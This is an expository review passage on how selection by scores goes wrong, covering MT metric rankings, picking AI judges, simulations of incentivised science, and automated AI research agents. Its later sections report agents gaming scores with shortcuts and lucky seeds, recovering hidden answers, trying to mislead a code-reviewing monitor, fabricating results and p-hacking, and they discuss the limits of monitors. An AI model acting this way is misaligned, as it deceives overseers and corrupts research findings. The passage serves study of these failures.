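The organisers pooled all the translations that year, so their method would have ranked a metric that doesn't use the translation above COMET, a strong and widely used metric. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, so a metric that only distinguishes hard sentences from easy ones can still match the experts' pooled scores fairly well. Pooling rain forecasts from a wet town and a dry one causes the same problem. Averaging over sentences removes it.

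The sentinels were built deliberately, but ordinary training also appears to produce metrics that behave like them. XCOMET-Ensemble's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with those of the source-only sentinel and only 0.65 with human scores. It almost never scored a translation longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although experts considered many of those translations perfect or nearly so. The similarity between XCOMET-Ensemble and the sentinels may partly reflect their similar design and training data. Despite these weaknesses, XCOMET-Ensemble still ranks second when metrics compare translations of the same sentence.

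Perrella and colleagues found that the tie threshold has a problem too. It helps only metrics with fine-grained scores, because it can turn small differences into ties but can't separate scores that are already equal. They added tiny random numbers to the scores of GEMBA-MQM, which gives only a limited set of values, so that its ties broke at random and nothing else changed. If the experts had scored no pairs as tied, the noisy copy would have ranked second and the original second to last. Choosing the threshold on held-out data did not solve the problem, because the ranking then depended on whether the held-out and test data had similar shares of ties. In WMT data, that share has ranged from 15% to 53%.

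The 2024 contest included the three sentinels as a standing check. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) used these sentinels to compare ways of ranking metrics. The source-only sentinel came 25th on three measures but 13th on a fourth, which is good evidence against the fourth.

### Choosing a judge with few human labels

A search for an AI judge usually has far less data than WMT. If 90% of outputs are acceptable, a random sample of 20 human-labeled outputs has a 12% chance of containing no bad ones. In that case, a judge that always approves agrees with every label, and its kappa is undefined (0/0).

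Small samples also lead to selection on noise. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges on 1,994 samples, each labelled by three experts. If all 54 had a true agreement rate of 85% and made independent errors, the highest measured rate would be less than two percentage points too high. With 20 samples, there would be an 88% chance that at least one judge agreed with every label.

Developers tune judges on samples of this size. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes an optimiser that added examples from 20 labelled cases to a judge's prompt. On ten other cases, a measure of alignment with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86, and the judge then graded all the remaining questions. Both people and the judge gave marks of 0, 0.5 or 1. If people gave 80% of answers a 1 and the rest a 0.5, a judge that always gave 1 would be off by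 only 0.1 on average. The improvement to 0.86 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well a judge that always gives the same mark would do on the same ten cases.

Larger samples do not always prevent overfitting. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers labelled 540 texts for faithfulness to their source data, then repeatedly revised a judge's prompt so that the model DeepSeek's ratings would match the labels. On 108 held-out texts, DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. Another model, Kimi, stayed at 0.71 with the same tuned prompt, and the researchers chose it as their main judge. The held-out sample is small, so chance may explain part of DeepSeek's fall. But the held-out check revealed the overfitting, and even the overfitted judge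 scored well above the zero that a judge giving every text the same rating would get.

Correcting a judge's scores may be safer than changing the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) used a small number of human labels to fit a statistical correction, and the corrected scores were consistently more accurate than the raw ones. An ordinary logistic regression also beat the raw scores, while putting labelled examples in the judge's prompt worked poorly. A correction has few parameters, so it is less prone to overfitting than a prompt. It cannot help when the judge always approves, because the verdicts don't vary.

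There is little direct evidence that an automatic procedure has chosen a worthless judge. The tuning experiments produced overfitting, not constant judges, and the tie threshold for REUSE came closest to a degenerate choice. One likely reason is that the candidates are usually capable language models with sensible prompts, so none of them approves everything. The risk should be greater when a search can also adjust a cut-off, such as the lowest mark that counts as a pass. Lowering the cut-off far enough makes any judge approve everything, and a search on raw agreement would raise its score by doing so whenever most of the newly passed outputs are acceptable.

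Related work on judges often addresses questions other than how to select one. *Metric Match* (2026), for example, selects which outputs people should label to estimate a judge's reliability, and explicitly leaves aside how to pick the best judge. A developer can use its estimates to check whether a judge passes a threshold for use, but if the threshold is 85% agreement and 90% of outputs are acceptable, a judge that always approves will pass. Adding such a judge to the candidates takes almost no effort, and if it ranks anywhere but last, the developer knows that the selection score needs changing.

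## Automated selection of research designs

Universities hire scientists partly by counting their publications, and AI companies have begun to use language models to try hundreds of research methods and keep the one with the best result. Both processes select among ways of doing research, and both can favour a method that scores well but produces little knowledge.

### Laboratories selected by publication count

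Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated a community of 100 honest laboratories. Each has a power $W$, the probability that it detects a true hypothesis, and an effort $e$ between 1 and 100. One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory wrongly finds support for a false hypothesis with probability

$$\alpha=\frac{W}{1+(1-W)e},$$

so effort prevents false positives. Effort also takes time, because a laboratory starts a study in any given time step with probability $1-0.2\log_{10}e$. It can publish a new finding only if the finding is positive.

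After each step, one of the older laboratories closes and a new one opens. The program draws ten laboratories at random, and the new laboratory copies the methods of the one with the most credit for publications, with small random changes. The table applies the formulas to three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Power | Effort | False positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
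|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| Careless | 0.8 | 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |
| Calls every hypothesis true | 1 | 75 | 100% | 62 | 90% |

All the laboratories started out careful. When Smaldino and McElreath let power change and held effort constant, the population evolved to resemble the laboratory in the last row. That laboratory is a null candidate, because its conclusion does not depend on its experiment. They concede that no real research group could get away with this. When they held power at 0.8 and let effort change, effort fell and false discoveries rose, towards the values in the second row.

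Copying successful laboratories is enough to produce this result, without any laboratory cheating or even trying to publish more. The careless laboratory also makes slightly more true discoveries than the careful one, about 8 per 100 steps compared with 5, but it publishes 60 false ones alongside them.

The evidence from real science is thinner. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. The average study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and power did not improve over that period despite repeated calls for larger samples. Selection by publication count would explain this, but so would tight budgets or a poor understanding of statistics.

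### Replication and the choice of hypotheses

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication did not stop laboratories' effort from declining, even when the penalty for a failed replication was 100 times the value of a publication. Effort eventually fell to its minimum even when half of all studies were replications. A simpler version of the model shows why. With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average, but the top performers are careless laboratories that nobody happened to catch, so copying the top performers partly selects for luck.

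In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) rewrote the simulation from its published description and confirmed the main results. They also found a coding error. Each laboratory was supposed to replicate studies at its inherited rate, but the original program always used the starting rate of 1%. The inherited rate therefore had no effect on success, and its reported rise to 8% was an artefact.

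In the corrected program, the replication rate climbs to nearly 100% and then falls, because the choice that earns more credit depends on a laboratory's effort. Journals in the model accept every replication, which earns half the credit of a new finding. A careful laboratory gets a positive result from only 12.5% of its new hypotheses, so ignoring penalties, it earns four times as much on average from a replication as from testing a new hypothesis. At minimum effort, 68% of new hypotheses give a positive result, and testing them earns more than replication. Effort ends up as low as it did before the correction, so the original conclusion stands.

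The rule for choosing which laboratory to copy does not seem to matter much either. According to Kohrt and colleagues, *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019) made a laboratory's chance of being copied proportional to its payoff and found similar results.

A more serious objection is that effort does more than prevent false positives. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories also use effort to choose better hypotheses, so that the share of true ones is

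$$\frac{b_0+b_1(e-1)}{e}.$$

With $b_0=0.01$ and $b_1=0.25$, raising effort from 1 to 10 raises the share of hypotheses that are true from 1% to about 23%. A careful laboratory then has more true findings to publish, so high effort can survive. Giving every laboratory the better hypotheses regardless of its effort did not have this effect, because a laboratory could cut its effort without losing them.

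Stewart and Plotkin also criticise the original formula for $\alpha$ because, if $W=1$, it gives a false positive rate of 100% however much effort the laboratory makes. They call this a pathology. In their version, a laboratory calls everything true only when its effort is minimal.

Their result refutes the claim in the 2016 paper that publication incentives necessarily degrade research. But the low-effort outcome is also stable in their model, so a community that starts close to it will stay there. Which model fits a given field depends on whether careful thought in that field leads to more publishable results, which neither paper measures.

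### Nine agents and one score

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a much faster selection of research methods in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an open research problem, a shared forum and a service that scored their results. The problem was weak-to-strong supervision, or training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

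The score was performance gap recovered (PGR). If $A_{\text{weak}}$ is the weak teacher's accuracy, $A_{\text{student}}$ the accuracy of the strong model after training on the teacher's labels, and $A_{\text{true}}$ its accuracy after training on correct labels, then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{true}}-A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

A student scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

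The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents did best when each started from a different, loosely worded research direction. Without these directions, most soon settled on similar ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the agents that lacked them still reached almost three times the human score.

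One of the methods they found, with a PGR of 0.93, contains a smaller search with a weak score of its own. It starts with contrast-consistent search, the method for finding a truth-like signal inside a language model. It then adjusts the student to be confident and to reverse its answer when the two replies change places. If $p$ is the predicted probability that the first reply is better and $p'$ is the same prediction after the swap, the fitness function is the average of

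$$\bigl(1-|p-(1-p')|\bigr)\,|2p-1|.$$

A student that always gives the same probability can score at most 0.25, but one that always prefers the longer reply gets a perfect 1. The method reduces the risk of the student settling on such a useless rule by first training it on the teacher's labels, and if the student still did so, the failure would show up in the PGR.

### Transfer to mathematics, code and production

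Wen and colleagues applied two methods found on the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves.

| Method | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second | – | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The best method's PGR of 0.47 on code was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. This transfer is the strongest evidence that the agents found a real improvement, since a method that only exploited quirks of the chat data should have failed on both new tasks. The second method relied on the strong model's own untrained judgement, which was much poorer on code.

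A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary says that the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the study identifies a different method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the method that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking for a one-letter answer was too crude a way to obtain the model's own preferences. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models on which they were found.

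### Shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data

The agents searched on the chat task because the other two tasks had proved too easy to exploit. In the mathematics data, each problem came with several proposed solutions, and an agent noticed that the most frequent answer was usually correct. If four solutions give the answers 12, 12, 12 and 7, the safest guess is that the first three are right, because wrong answers can differ from one another in many ways.

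Wen and colleagues had tried to prevent shortcuts in the coding data. They balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not predict correctness. They also used solutions from several language models, so that the data would not reflect only one model's style. But this mix created a new shortcut. The agents grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct ones. If one model's programs are right 80% of the time and another's 20%, an agent that can tell the two models apart can judge the programs with 80% accuracy without checking any code.

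Normalising the score doesn't expose such a shortcut. Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate and a student trained on correct labels is 90% accurate. A rule that accepts the most frequent answer might be right 84% of the time, which gives

$$\frac{0.84-0.60}{0.90-0.60}=0.80.$$

The baseline is the teacher's accuracy, and the teacher doesn't use the shortcut. The rule is therefore scored as recovering 80% of the gap, although it uses neither the teacher's labels nor the strong model's abilities.

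Held-out data from the same source doesn't help either, because the shortcut is a real pattern that holds there too. Wen and colleagues even tested on harder problems than those used for training, and methods that exploited these patterns still did well. If each harder problem comes with several solutions, the most frequent answer will still often be right, and if the same models wrote the programs, style will still distinguish one model's programs from another's.

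A researcher who knows about a shortcut can use it as the baseline. In the example, the most-frequent-answer rule would then score 0, and a method would have to beat 84% to score above 0. The researcher can also remove the pattern, for instance by keeping one solution per problem or taking all the programs from a single model. Both remedies require noticing the pattern first, and none of the researchers had predicted these exploits. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found other exploits.

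Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, calls the distance between the computed score and true quality the proxy-quality gap. In simplified notation it is

$$\Delta=|\,e-q\,|,$$

where $e$ is the evaluator's score for a run and $q$ is the true quality of the method it returns. The definition treats scores that are too high and too low alike, but a search doesn't, since it keeps the runs with the highest $e$. Akhbari calls the resulting loss an "overfitting tax" that grows with the number of runs compared. The term fits selection on noise better than it fits these shortcuts. A method that accepts the most frequent answer is overrated on every run, so an agent can benefit from it on the first submission.

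The shortcuts arose without any instruction to look for them, although the study doesn't report how often this happened. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used them. The chat result therefore doesn't depend on these two shortcuts, but the chat data may contain others that nobody has noticed.

### Random seeds and submission caps

The agents could submit results to the scoring service as often as they liked, and some used this to select on noise. They trained a model with many random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in training), kept the highest-scoring version, and used it to train the next generation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set. Some agents also used the scores to recover answers they were not supposed to see.

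Limiting the number of submissions worked only when agents were allowed about ten in hundreds of hours of research. With higher, more practical limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the same exploits returned. Limits do little to stop agents from picking lucky seeds, partly because cutting the number of seeds tried from 100 to 10 reduces the expected gain only from 2.5 to 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. Limits also can't stop a shortcut that works every time, because an agent needs only one submission to use it.

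Seed selection probably doesn't explain much of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, because the rise is very large and the best method then did almost as well on mathematics. But it does make the exact figure of 0.97 doubtful, and it makes the comparison with the human researchers less fair, since the agents had far more attempts.

### Several benchmarks and a capability check

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used a score that is harder to satisfy with a narrow trick. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 were asked to train small language models to stop ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

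Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the closed fraction $c$, a normalised score that is 0 for the untrained model and 1 for a perfect model. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, $(c_1c_2\cdots c_k)^{1/k}$, with a score of zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Suppose a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third. Its ordinary average is 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. A method that closes 40% on all three has a mean of 40% by either measure, so it ranks higher under the geometric mean.

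However, the geometric mean is very sensitive near zero. If luck raises the result on the third benchmark in the example from 0 to 1%, the overall score jumps from 0 to 19%. An agent whose method has no effect on one benchmark therefore has a good reason to rerun it in case chance produces a nonzero result.

A model that refused every request would be a null candidate, but it would get a perfect score for resisting harmful requests. To catch models damaged by training, the evaluator also runs a capability check that tests general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. It rejects a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's, as it would for a model that refused everything.

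This rule allows a fair amount of damage. On a test of 200 questions, for example, a model that started at 60% could lose 13 percentage points and still pass, because the two intervals would overlap. The rule might also pass a model that answers arithmetic questions normally but refuses harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Chen and colleagues checked for such refusals in larger models, but the standard check for the small ones included only the three capability tests.

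The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking, 82% for deception, 67% for disguised harmful requests and 26% for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Each figure is the highest of roughly 150 scores, and Chen and colleagues say that this biases it upwards.

The researchers therefore ran two further checks. The first was a benchmark that the agents never saw, on which the top method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. They used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it served as validation data. The final test was Petri, a tool in which one AI system tests another in conversations of several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost every comparison. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not carry over.

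The study also compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents passed the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. The humans submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, while the agents revised theirs through dozens of attempts. Any human idea that missed one benchmark also scored zero under the geometric mean. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

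In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Here Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the released model's true lead may be larger.

### Cheating in 1,601 research runs

Agents in the August study had fewer ways to reach the answers. They submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions. Before each run, a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the code matched the agent's written description of the method.

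After the runs, another AI monitor searched the full records, including the agents' written reasoning. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some did more than one of these. Only one of the 39 runs reached the top three for its problem, by rerunning a method that already worked well, and none became a reported result.

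The 2.4% covers only the cases the monitor caught. If it caught half of them, the true rate would be about 5%, and if it caught one in ten, about 24%. The monitor was also the same model as the agents, so it might have overlooked tricks the agents did not recognise as cheating. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal attempts to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

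The low rate doesn't show that the August agents are more honest than those in the April study. The April study reported no rate to compare it with, and the August agents had less access to the answers and knew that a monitor would read their code.

### Audits of AI scientist systems

Some systems automate the whole research process, from idea to finished paper. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The task was to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, and the researchers invented it so that the systems could not have seen it before.

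Luo and colleagues reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels to check whether the systems looked at them. With 20% reversed, even a system that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the labels. Neither system looked at the test labels, and the researchers found no sign that either deliberately reported only flattering measures, although the order in which the instructions listed the measures could affect which one a system chose.

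When the systems chose 4 benchmarks from a list of 20, they tended to pick those on which earlier methods had scored well, or the first few on the list. Picking benchmarks with high earlier scores favours easy problems. But the systems didn't favour benchmarks on which their own methods did well, so their choices look more like a poor habit than an attempt to raise their scores.

The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiments to report. Both used an internal score that included test results, and both favoured experiments with strong test results even when the training or validation results were weak, which is a typical sign of luck. The designers had built selection on the test data into the search, so no agent had to discover this exploit.

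Readers of the finished papers would have little chance of noticing the faults. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require logs and code. The August study's monitors had this kind of access, but 74% accuracy is still low enough to be a reason for caution about any count of detected cases.

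*MLR-Bench* (2025), which introduces a set of 201 open-ended research tasks, reports that coding agents gave fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. According to Akhbari, this means 8 of 10 audited tasks. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The problem was clearly common among those agents, but they date from early 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about current ones.

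### Searching for a significant result

In the social sciences, the score is often a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. When there is no effect, a single analysis chosen in advance gives a significant result 5% of the time, but choosing the lowest p-value from many analyses gives one more often.

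Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (*Inference After Coding Agents*, 2026) gave four coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The share of runs in which an agent reported a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98%, with GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Someone who ran independent tests and reported the best result would need about 15 tests to get a significant result 54% of the time, and about 76 to get one 98% of the time.

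The request made a null result unwelcome, though it didn't tell the agents to search for significance. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had tried, but this did not solve the problem, because the data had also influenced which analyses they tried.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on the fact that, unlike a human researcher, an agent can repeat its work from the beginning without remembering the first attempt. They run the agent again on many subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate

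$$\lambda=\frac{\Pr(\text{agent chooses the analysis}\mid\text{its p-value is at most }p)}{\Pr(\text{agent chooses the analysis})},$$

where $p$ is the p-value that the agent first reported. If there is no real effect, a fixed analysis gives a p-value of $p$ or less with probability $p$. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a p-value when the agent has chosen the analysis is therefore $\lambda p$. If the agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when it looks good, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06.

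In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%. Like a permutation test, it requires repeating the whole search many times. The agent's choices must also settle into a stable pattern as the data grow. The correction assumes that nobody changed the instructions after seeing a result, so it cannot correct for a person who keeps asking the agent to try again.

The agents did not always select this way. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout. On a different data set, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.4 times as often when the result was significant.

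*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found a weaker effect with a more direct request. It told two coding agents to try several defensible approaches and select the result closest to a given hypothesis. Over 20 runs each, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the margin of error. The instruction affected how one agent described its results more than it affected the estimates. In one run, an agent loosened the usual significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

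The two studies may disagree partly because they used different agents, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. An agent that can report any compelling finding can choose among many outcomes and groups of people, and some of the results will look significant by chance. An agent with a fixed hypothesis has fewer analyses to choose from, and if they all give similar estimates, it gains little by searching among them.
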